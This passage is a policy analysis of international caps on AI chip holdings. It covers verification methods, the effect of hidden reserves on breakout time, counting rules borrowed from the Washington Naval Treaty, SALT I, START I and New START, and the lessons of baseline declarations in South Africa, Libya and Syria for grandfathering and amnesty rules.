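The Megaspeed case is a small-scale example. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found equipment containing about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, came to light only because someone compared imports with an inventory. This was a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of those chips reached China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ownership was opaque, so a regulator could not have determined who controlled the chips from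 a sales record with the company's name on it.

A hidden stockpile can go undetected even when production records are accurate. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei bought more than two million advanced chip dies from TSMC through shell companies. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but not who would end up with them. An inspector who only compared factory output with sales would have found nothing wrong, because every die had a buyer. Visits to the buyers' premises would have had a better chance of exposing the scheme.

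*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds checks that don't depend on chip records. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the suppliers of those components can reveal projects that no chip company knows about. Inspectors can visit a data centre during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do when they verify a plant's design. Satellite images and public reports can help them decide which suspicious sites to visit. Baker and colleagues concede that a well-hidden site would be hard to detect with these methods if its operators kept strict secrecy.

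People who know about a violation may be the best source in such cases. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and such programmes have worked in other fields. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. Unlike a satellite, a whistleblower can also explain what a building is for. But a smaller site employs fewer people, so this check weakens at about the same sizes as the others. It also works poorly where informants face severe punishment.

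*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that work with little or no access, such as satellite surveillance, from those that need the consent of the country under suspicion, such as inspections. If a country refuses an inspection, that is some evidence that it is hiding something, but the others still don't know how many chips it has. In an August 2026 report, IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without consent, and that the government track sales of American chips. Both would be useful before any agreement exists, because tracking that starts later can't recover records that nobody kept.

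In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) find that even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, governments could probably verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need large investments in equipment first. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible, but they warn that most of the methods they examined still need years of development. The simplest method, counting chips in declared buildings and installing cameras, could start immediately, and a cap on holdings mostly requires this kind of counting.

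### How a lower cap reduces the tolerable error

A low cap leaves less room for error in estimating hidden chips. The table compares a country that complies fully with one that declares the maximum and hides another 100,000 H100-equivalents, under two caps. The breakout times are for 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| | Cap of 10 million | Cap of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserve as a share of the cap | 1% | 100% |
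| Violator's total compared with a compliant rival's | 1.01 times | 2 times |
| Breakout time with declared chips only | 2.9 days | 292 days |
| Breakout time with declared and hidden chips | 2.9 days | 146 days |

The hidden reserve makes almost no difference under the high cap. A country allowed 10 million H100-equivalents can finish the run in three days with its declared chips, so it has little reason to hide more. Under the low cap, the same reserve halves the breakout time and gives the violator twice the computing power of a rival that complied. The low cap still provides far more warning, 146 days compared with three, but only if the authority knows that the reserve is no larger than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

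Lowering the cap also has diminishing returns when some chips may be hidden. With a hidden reserve of 100,000 chips, lowering the cap from 10 million to one million lengthens the breakout time from 3 days to 27, and lowering it to 100,000 lengthens it to 146 days. A cap of 10,000 adds only another four months, and even a complete ban on declared chips would lengthen the breakout time to only 292 days. Once the cap is well below the plausible size of the hidden reserve, the authority gains more from finding hidden chips than from confiscating declared ones.

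The formula also gives the cap for a desired warning time. Suppose governments want at least 180 days before anyone can complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. No violator may then have more than about 162,000 H100-equivalents in total. If inspectors are confident that nobody has hidden more than 20,000, the cap can be as high as 142,000. If they can only rule out reserves above 100,000, the cap can be no higher than 62,000. If the hidden reserve could be as large as 300,000, no cap can guarantee 180 days.

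These calculations support the MIRI drafters' argument that the number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. A register that located 99% of the world's chips at the end of 2025 would still have left about 200,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. If one country held them all, it could have completed the run in 146 days. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, governments will be able to tolerate fewer missing chips.

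A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* explains why this is a particular problem for a policy that limits chips but not research: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". Under a holdings cap, researchers would keep publishing better methods, or spies would steal them, and a hidden cluster could use them immediately. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project chose to restrict algorithms and let compute grow, which makes a hidden reserve a shrinking share of the world's chips. But that choice also creates a much larger stock of chips that a government could seize. A holdings cap therefore makes more sense to someone who worries more about the seizure of declared chips than about secret ones.

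## Counting rules in naval and nuclear arms treaties

A counting rule sets how much each item adds to a party's total. Governments plan their forces around that total, so they tend to build more of whatever the rule undercounts or leaves out. Four arms treaties signed between 1922 and 2010 each used a different rule, and each rule has a close counterpart for chips.

### The Washington Naval Treaty: total tonnage

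In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The ceilings were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches in calibre. Aircraft carriers had separate totals and a limit of 27,000 tons per ship.

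The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) lists the 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep. With a few exceptions, the three largest navies had to scrap all their others, including those under construction. The tonnage ceilings applied only to replacements, so a navy could start above its ceiling. The tonnage of France's listed ships exceeded its ceiling by 24%. Britain also kept the *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well over the limit for new ships.

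A ship weighs more with full tanks than with empty ones, so the powers needed a common way to weigh it. They defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship that is manned, armed and supplied for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. A designer could therefore give a ship more fuel, and so a longer range, while using little more of the navy's allowance. Ships already in service kept their old national ratings, so the powers did not have to remeasure them.

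The main exception allowed each navy to build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons and, to save money, to convert them from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. According to Naval Gazing (2018), the United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The converted ships counted toward each navy's carrier total, which had room for them. A limit on carriers' guns prevented navies from adding a flight deck to a battleship and counting it as a carrier.

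The Washington treaty set no total for warships of 10,000 tons or less with guns of up to 8 inches, so navies built "treaty cruisers" close to both limits. Its definition of a carrier also covered only ships over 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count against the carrier total. The parties closed that gap in the London treaty of 1930, which defines a carrier by its purpose, "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The Washington limits ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

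A cap on total chip performance, measured in TPP (the US export-control score), would resemble the tonnage rule. Both use a rating that inspectors can check without knowing how the owner uses the item. Both also leave out something useful, since the tonnage rule excludes fuel and TPP excludes memory bandwidth. The treaty cruisers show the risk of exempting all chips below a high threshold. Like those ships, Nvidia's H20 was designed to fall just below a limit, in this case the US export thresholds.

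### SALT I: launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I accords in May 1972. One of them, the five-year Interim Agreement, limited long-range missiles by counting their launchers, which were land-based silos and submarine launch tubes. The ceiling was roughly what each side already had or was building. The main exception, according to the text in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, was that a party could add submarine launchers if they replaced an equal number of older launchers on land or at sea.

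The agreement did not limit warheads or bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that both sides could therefore enlarge their forces by fitting missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, puts the United States five years ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology.

American officials knew that the rule limited launchers but not warheads. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of US briefing notes, new warheads would increase the Minuteman missile force's total from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100. The United States gave up little by freezing land-based launchers because it had no plans to build more, and the freeze stopped the Soviet Union from adding to its own. By the time START I replaced this approach, each side had more than 10,000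 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers.

A cap on the number of chips, servers or racks would be equivalent to a limit on missile launchers. The Minuteman programme increased the number of warheads by about 90% without adding a launcher. A company under a unit cap could increase its computing power by more than that by replacing its H100s with B200s. SALT I tried to limit such improvements in missiles by forbidding significant increases in silo size. A similar limit on server size would probably do little, since chip designers can fit more computing power into the same space.

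Negotiators would also have a reason to choose the rule that suits their own plans, as the Americans did in 1972. A country with access to the fastest chips would gain from a cap on units, because it could keep upgrading its chips while the cap stopped its rival from adding more.

### START I: a fixed number for each missile type

The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and to 6,000 warheads on them. Looking inside every missile was impractical, so the parties agreed on a number of warheads for each type and multiplied it by the number of deployed launchers, whatever the missiles carried. An empty silo counted as full until its owner destroyed it. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) reports that the United States left 100 silos empty between 2005 and 2008 but never destroyed them, so they still counted toward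 the treaty's limits.

This method is called attribution, and it can undercount warheads if a missile's owner tests it with fewer than it can carry. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* addresses this with two rules for new types of missile. Each new type counted as at least the largest number of warheads that its owner had released, or practised releasing, in a flight test. Most new types also had a minimum based on throw-weight, the payload that a missile can lift. The parties took 40% of the throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, and rounded down. If a missile could lift 2,000 kg and its lightest tested warhead weighed 150 kg, the result was 800 / 150 = 5.3, so the missile counted as at least five warheads even if its owner had tested it with only three.

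The treaty's main exception was a discount for bombers. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but could carry up to 20. The Soviet equivalent counted as 8 and could carry 16. These rates applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers, and any beyond that counted as the number of missiles they were equipped to carry. Bombers not equipped for these missiles counted as one warhead each, although they could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. The discount meant that weapons on bombers used up less of the warhead limit, which favoured the slowest part of each force and the one less useful for a surprise attack.

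A party could lower the number of warheads attributed to some existing missiles by removing warheads, a practice called "downloading". The treaty limited downloading to 1,250 warheads per side. If a party took more than two warheads off a missile type, it also had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one, so that it could not easily put the warheads back.

An agreed list of scores for chip models would work like attribution. Every H100 would count as 1, whether it was training a model, serving customers or in storage. A minimum score, such as 40% of the score of the fastest chip made from the same basic silicon, could deal with chips that a designer has deliberately slowed. The H20's score would then rise from 0.15 to 0.40, and a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow 250,000 H20s instead of 669,000. That would be harsh if the missing circuits are permanently disabled,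 because the chip could never regain its speed the way a downloaded missile can regain its warheads.

Discounts are riskier. At full scores, the company with the mixed fleet of 60,000 H100s, 10,000 B200s and 100,000 H20s has 97,700 H100-equivalents and could add about 15,500 H20s before reaching the cap. If the negotiators agreed to count H20s at half their score because companies mostly use them to run models, the company could add 131,000.

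### New START: warheads actually deployed

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. Their previous agreement, the 2002 Moscow Treaty, had a warhead limit but no counting rules, so each side used its own definition. Russia left out bomber weapons, while the United States included those stored near its bombers.

NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* sets three ceilings for each side: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The third ceiling stopped either side from keeping many empty launchers that it could quickly load. The parties counted the warheads actually on each missile, so a missile that could carry three but was loaded with one counted as one warhead.

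The main exception was bombers, each of which counted as one warhead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the negotiators settled on an arbitrary number.

To see the effect of all these rules, suppose a country has 100 missiles of a type that can carry three warheads but loads only one on each. It also has 20 bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles.

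| Rule | Missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (launchers) | 100 | not counted | 100 launchers |
| START I (attributed warheads, US bomber rate) | 300 | 200 | 500 warheads |
| New START (deployed warheads) | 100 | 20 | 120 warheads |
| What the force could carry | 300 | 400 | 700 warheads |

New START's total is closest to the number of warheads the missiles carry day to day and furthest from the number the force could carry in a crisis. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, a critical commentary, argued that the treaty might not require any real cut in deployed warheads. The Moscow Treaty had allowed 1,700 to 2,200, so a country already at the lower figure had only 150 to remove, and it could make that reduction on paper by counting each bomber as one warhead.

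Counting the warheads actually on the missiles requires far more information than attribution does. The two sides kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, updated it every six months and notified each other of changes in between. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which for a missile was usually the manufacturer's serial number. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk. A missile at an undeclared site, or at a site other than the one listed for it in the database, would have been a violation.

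Under New START, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where the hosts gave inspectors a list of the warheads on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile at random and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to protect secret details. The other eight were at places such as storage and repair sites, where inspectors checked undeployed weapons and confirmed conversions. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 328 inspections and 25,017 notifications before Russia suspended its participation.

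Conversion was much easier under New START than under START I, which required a party to destroy a silo or cut the missile section out of a submarine. The United States disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its missile submarines and removed the nuclear equipment from 30 of its B-52 bombers. The disabled tubes and converted bombers no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, though the submarines and aircraft stayed in service.

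### After New START expired

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then stopped sending its own. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites US assessments that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Both countries had planned their forces around the limits, which probably helped keep them roughly within those limits for a while without inspections.

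New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year, without verification, and the United States did not reply. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

The options for expansion came largely from what New START had not counted or had let the parties convert. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) says that Congress required the 30 converted B-52s to be made nuclear-capable again. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the US Air Force said it was ready to do that and to put more warheads on its land-based missiles. Congress had also set aside $62 million that could pay for reopening the submarine tubes.

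The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to add warheads to its submarines, where it considers 400 to 500 more a realistic number. Russia could in theory raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60%, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

No replacement was in sight by late 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, meeting in Shenzhen in November, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. It could make the same argument about chips, since it has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing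 power.

### One chip fleet under two rules

Counting the work that chips do is the equivalent of counting deployed warheads. The authority could add up the operations each chip performs in a quarter and divide the total by the number an H100 would perform at 40% of its rated speed, the rate assumed for a busy chip. An H100 that trains models all quarter would count as 1, and one that stays switched off would count as 0.

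The table applies this rule and a fixed-score rule to the company with the mixed fleet. In this quarter, the company keeps 10,000 H100s as spares. Its H20s serve users at only 10% of their rated speed because they spend most of their time reading from memory.

| Chips | Activity | Fixed-score total (H100-equivalents) | Measured-use total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s | Training at 40% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
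| 10,000 H100s | Switched off | 10,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 B200s | Training at 40% | 22,730 | 22,730 |
| 100,000 H20s | Serving users at 10% | 14,950 | 3,740 |
| All 170,000 | | 97,680 | 76,470 |

Under a cap of 100,000, the fixed-score rule lets the company add about 2,300 H100s. The measured-use rule lets it add 23,500 if they are busy, and any number if they stay switched off. A company could store a million idle H100s without changing its reported total. If the agreement collapsed, it could connect them and start a large training run, much as the United States could load the weapons stored at its bomber bases.

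Measured use also shares a drawback with any cap based on output, which is that better software can put an owner over the limit. If the company turned on its spare H100s and a software update raised its training chips from 40% to 50% of rated speed, its total would rise to about 107,000. It would then have to slow its chips down or switch some off. That may be the right result for a rule on how companies use their chips, but it makes measured use a poor basis for limiting what they hold.

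A fixed score also requires less intrusive inspections. A rule based on measured use requires trustworthy records of what every chip has done, and an operator could falsify those records more easily than it could hide a room full of servers.

### How far the comparison holds

The nuclear treaties are an imperfect precedent for a holdings cap because they mainly limited deployed weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile in early 2026, of which some 1,930 were in storage. New START did not limit or track those in storage. A holdings cap would have to cover chips in storage, so the Washington treaty is the closer match because it dealt with every capital ship a navy had.

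The most obvious difference is that the world has millions of AI chips, whereas the Washington negotiators could list 70 ships by name and New START allowed each side at most 800 launchers and bombers. Over about twelve years, the United States and Russia sent each other a total of roughly 2,100 notifications a year under New START, or about 1.3 for each launcher and bomber allowed. At that rate, 10 million chips would generate 13 million notifications a year. A chip register would therefore have to be largely automatic, and it might track whole servers or racks instead of single chips.

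Large numbers are less of a problem for inspections. If 1% of the entries in a register were wrong, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the register listed 100,000 chips or 10 million. By comparison, if 5% of Russia's missiles had carried extra warheads, New START's inspectors would have had about a 40% chance of finding one with ten random picks in a year. But sampling a register only tests the chips listed in it. Satellites are much less help with unlisted chips than with silos and submarines, because they cannot count chips inside a building.

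Ownership is a harder problem. Warships and nuclear missiles belong to governments, and both the Washington treaty and New START restricted their transfer to other countries. Private companies own most AI chips and routinely sell them, rent them out or use them as shared investments. A government that accepts a national cap therefore has to divide it among companies and track chips as they are sold and rented.

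Chips also change faster than the treaties allowed for. The Washington powers generally had to wait 20 years to replace a capital ship, and they scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight years. About three-fifths of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. Attribution can still work if the authority assigns each new model a score before it goes on sale. START I listed 18 existing missile types and had rules for new ones, and a list of AI chip models would not need to be much longer.

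The comparison with arms treaties is weakest on civilian use, because most AI chips do commercial work, whereas scrapping a battleship or a warhead takes nothing from ordinary users. The treaties dealt with dual-use equipment by requiring the two versions to look different or be kept apart. The Washington Naval Treaty barred its parties from preparing merchant ships for guns in peacetime, except by strengthening their decks for small guns. Under New START, nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of the same type had to be distinguishable and normally use separate bases. An H100 looks the same in civilian and military use, so a rule that counted civilian chips at a reduced rate would be much harder to enforce than a similar rule for bombers.

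In one respect chips are easier to count than warships or missiles, because very few companies make and package them, and manufacturers already put serial numbers on many of their products. Under START I and New START, a new missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory, but counted towards the ceilings only once it was deployed. A holdings cap could go further and count each chip when it leaves the packaging plant, with its serial number and model already in the register. For chips sold before the register began, the authority would have to rely on what owners declare.

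## Declaring existing stocks and deciding what may be kept

Millions of chips would already be in use on the date a cap took effect, and the authority would learn about many of them from their owners. Each owner would submit a baseline declaration listing the chips it held on that date. The authority would then have to check the list and decide whether an owner above the cap may keep any of the excess.

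### What a declaration would contain

A useful declaration would give at least five facts about each chip.

| Entry | Purpose | How inspectors can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sets the chip's score | Part number or speed test |
| Serial number | Stops an owner from presenting one chip at two sites | Manufacturer's records |
| Owner, and operator if different | Settles whose cap the chip counts against | Invoices, leases, loan documents |
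| Site, down to the rack | Lets inspectors find the chip | Visit |
| Status (running, spare, under repair, in transit, awaiting scrap) | Explains why a chip may be idle or absent | Power-on test, repair and shipping records |

Owners would normally want to declare too few chips, but if the rules let them keep old chips above the cap, some would want to declare too many. A company with 1.4 million H100-equivalents could declare 1.5 million, buy another 100,000 later and pass them off as old. Serial numbers would expose this, because the manufacturer knows when it made each chip.

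Under a corporate cap, a senior officer could certify the company's list and face personal liability for deliberate falsehoods, and an outside auditor could check it. Under a national cap, the government would combine the companies' lists, add its own chips and take responsibility for the total. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires member states to declare their chemical weapons, which they must then destroy, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verifies the declarations. If inspectors wrote the list themselves, a government could blame them for any omissions.

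Very small holdings may not be worth listing. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commentary predicts that few loose chips will be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the larger clusters. Its draft treaty therefore calls only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent.

### Correct or complete

A declaration is correct if every listed chip exists and matches its description, and complete if the owner has no other chips. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations about nuclear inspections in the 1990s, treats this distinction as a main theme of the South African case.

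Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct by picking entries at random and looking for the chips. Testing whether it is complete requires evidence from outside the declaration. For example, inspectors could draw 300 serial numbers from Nvidia's sales records and check that each chip appears in somebody's declaration or in a record of destruction. If 1% of the chips sold were missing from both, a sample of that size would probably include at least one of them. But a missing chip might have been scrapped before anyone had to report it, and the test cannot find chips that never appeared in the sales records.

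Inspectors could also calculate how many chips each owner should have. Suppose a company declares 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its suppliers delivered 1.72 million, and it can document that it sold 120,000 and scrapped 60,000. It should therefore have 1.54 million, which is 40,000 more than it declared. The missing chips may have broken and been thrown away without being recorded, or they may be in a secret building, where they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a week. Inspectors would need repair records, electricity bills and interviews with staff to tell which.

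### South Africa and Libya

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that September. The country also declared its nuclear facilities and material, according to the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre. Four days after the signing, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete.

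Inspectors began work in South Africa in November 1991, according to *在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an article in the IAEA's bulletin. Just checking that the declaration was correct took several months. The inspectors measured the nuclear material and compared the results with operating and accounting records from when the plants were running. They depended on the South African authorities for access to closed plants and old files.

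The declaration did not mention that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this on 24 March 1993, 18 months after the inspection agreement, and said the country had already dismantled its programme of seven devices. The omission broke no rule, because the treaty required South Africa to account for existing material and facilities but not past weapons work. Inspectors had already become suspicious when they saw a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal.

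The IAEA then added nuclear weapons experts to its team and extended the investigation to the old programme. It reported to its members in 1992 and again in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), and it found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete. This took about two years, even though the government was cooperating. South Africa had an extensive nuclear industry, so the task was complex and required a lot of staff and money. The inspectors relied on old records, which suggests that a chip declaration should include several years of purchases, sales and disposals so that inspectors can reconstruct the stock.

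Libya's opening declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,000 empty aerial bombs. Inspectors verified these stocks, and Libya began to destroy them. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared a further stock that included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which OPCW inspectors examined in January 2012. The hidden stock was small by weight but ready to use, and it had gone undeclared for nearly eight years.

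### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes and submitted its formal declaration on 23 October. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW completes first round of verification activities in Syria* (2013) reports that inspectors had finished checking 21 of the 23 declared sites by 27 October. Some of Syria's first figures were only ranges, and Syria replaced them with exact amounts after inspectors had taken an inventory, according to The Jordan Times. A Canadian official told parliament that Canada, its main partners and the OPCW considered the declaration "pretty accurate" (openparliament.ca). Syria reported roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW later verified that all the declared chemicals removed from the country had been destroyed.

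The completeness of Syria's declaration was still in dispute more than twelve years later. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems that inspectors had raised since 2014, and they had resolved only seven by May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none did so anywhere in 2013, according to OPCW (2014).

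Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and archives. In May 2026, inspectors found more than 70 undeclared rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for the nerve agent sarin and equipment for mixing it (Abdulghany, 2026, *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*). Some rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, which killed an estimated 1,400 people. Fernando Arias, then the head of the OPCW, told members that the find confirmed what inspectors had suspected since 2014, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

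Even a willing government has found the work slow. Fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave for several weeks in the spring of 2026. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. By October, Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*).

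*Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (L'Orient Today, 2026) reports that in August, OPCW inspectors verified that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions verified as destroyed since 2014. In November, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). But Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible. He told *Arms Control Today* that Israeli air strikes were part of the difficulty (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Inspectors cannot easily account for weapons destroyed before they arrived.

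It should be easier to check whether a declaration is complete for most AI chips than for Syria's chemical weapons, because Syria made its weapons in secret, while most advanced chips come from a few companies with their own sales records. That advantage shrinks if a government controls a chip maker and can falsify its books. A chip hidden for twelve years would be nearly useless, whereas old chemical shells can remain dangerous for decades. But even the two years that South Africa's inventory took would be a long time in AI development.

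### Errors, late declarations and amnesties

Large owners will make mistakes in their first declarations. If a clerk entered 10,000 H20s as H100s, the company would overstate its holdings by 8,500 H100-equivalents. The authority could allow corrections without penalty for the first few months, as the OPCW accepted Syria's corrected figures. After that, it could treat corrections that owners volunteer more leniently than those made after an inspector finds the error. It should be more suspicious if all of an owner's mistakes lower its total.

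A late declaration must carry the same obligations as a timely one. According to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), the OPCW holds that Syria's duties survived the change of government, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted that Syria formally declare and destroy the weapons found in May. The penalties were more flexible. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and at first required it to resolve every outstanding issue before restoring them. In November 2025, they let the OPCW's executive council take partial progress into account. The rights returned in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), well before Syria's inventory was complete. Keeping the suspension until then would have punished the new government for what Assad had hidden.

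An amnesty could encourage owners to declare hidden chips before anyone finds them. Waldo Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said that the government had kept its former arsenal secret partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Some chip owners would have similar fears. A middleman who declared smuggled chips, for example, might be confessing to a crime under US export law, and a promise not to prosecute would remove that deterrent.

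But immunity alone may not persuade an owner to declare chips it would then have to surrender. Ten thousand H100s were worth about $310 million at mid-2025 prices. If the owner thought it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, it would expect to save money by hiding them unless getting caught cost more than about $1.25 billion, including the loss of the chips. An amnesty that let the owner keep using the chips under monitoring would be much more attractive. It should count the chips at full score, since a discount would reward owners for having hidden them, and it should happen only once, or owners would wait for the next one.

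### Secrecy about sites and customers

Owners have good reasons not to publish a complete declaration. A list of sites and racks would help thieves and saboteurs, and a list of customers would help competitors. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps comparable details in declarations confidential. NZ Herald reported that the US State Department cited OPCW rules when it declined to publicly discuss its assessment of Syria's declaration, which ran to more than 700 pages.

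A chip authority could likewise show its inspectors everything, give other governments totals for each site, and publish only each owner's overall total. Inspectors would need customers' names to enforce a cap that counts rented chips, but usually not to enforce a cap on ownership. Too much secrecy would also weaken the completeness test, because journalists, researchers and former employees can't point out a missing building if they don't know which buildings the owner declared. Publishing the approximate locations of large sites would do owners little harm, since many are already public.

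### Chips in transit or on order

Chips in transit on the baseline date could be declared twice or not at all. The simplest solution is to require both parties to list the shipment and the sender to count the chips in its stock until the receiver confirms delivery.

Chips on order are harder to classify, because the buyer may have paid a deposit but doesn't yet hold them. Suppose the company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents has ordered another 600,000. If the authority treats orders as existing holdings, the company can keep 2.1 million. Companies could also easily invent or enlarge orders just before the limit began. A safer rule would list orders separately and count each chip in full on delivery, so that a company above the cap would have to cancel its orders or resell the chips. The Washington Naval Treaty was similarly strict about most unfinished capital ships.

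### Forms of grandfathering

Grandfathering lets owners keep chips they held before the limit, on special terms. To compare the main forms, suppose the cap is one million H100-equivalents, and a company declares 1.5 million and retires a tenth of its original chips each year. If it gave none up early, it would still have 1.05 million of the old chips after three years.

| Form | Most it can hold at the start | Most it can hold after three years | New purchases |
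|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption: old chips never count | 2.5 million | 2.05 million | One million at once |
| Old chips count, but the company may keep them without replacement | 1.5 million | 1.05 million | None until the total falls below the cap |
| Two-year grace period | 1.5 million | 1 million | None for two years, then replacements up to the cap |
| Excess kept only under monitoring | 1.5 million | 1.35 million | Replacements for the million outside the special regime |
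| Old chips count at two-thirds of their score | 1.5 million | 1.35 million | Two for every three old chips retired |

Full exemption is by far the most generous form, because the company can buy a whole new allowance on top of its old fleet. If it cannot replace retired chips, the company takes three years and four months to come down to the cap, and it has an incentive to keep old chips running as long as possible. Under the two-year grace period, retirements reduce its stock to 1.2 million chips by the deadline, when it has to give up another 200,000.

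With monitoring, 350,000 of the 500,000 excess chips would remain after three years, but the company could use them only for permitted work such as serving existing models. Restricting the connections between chips could enforce this. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which could carry answers to customers but not the data needed for distributed training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. A tamper-resistant device attached to each chip could eventually do more, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

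Counting old chips at a reduced score is easy to administer, but the result depends heavily on the size of the discount. If old chips count at two-thirds of their score, the company in the example starts exactly at the cap. At half, it could buy another 250,000 chips on the first day and hold 1.75 million, more than it had before the limit.

### Fairness to investors and to rivals

The case for grandfathering is that owners bought their chips lawfully, often with borrowed money, and have customers who rely on those chips. Forcing a company to give up a third of its fleet at once would punish it for investing before the rule existed. It would probably also make large owners, and the governments that listen to them, fight harder against the cap.

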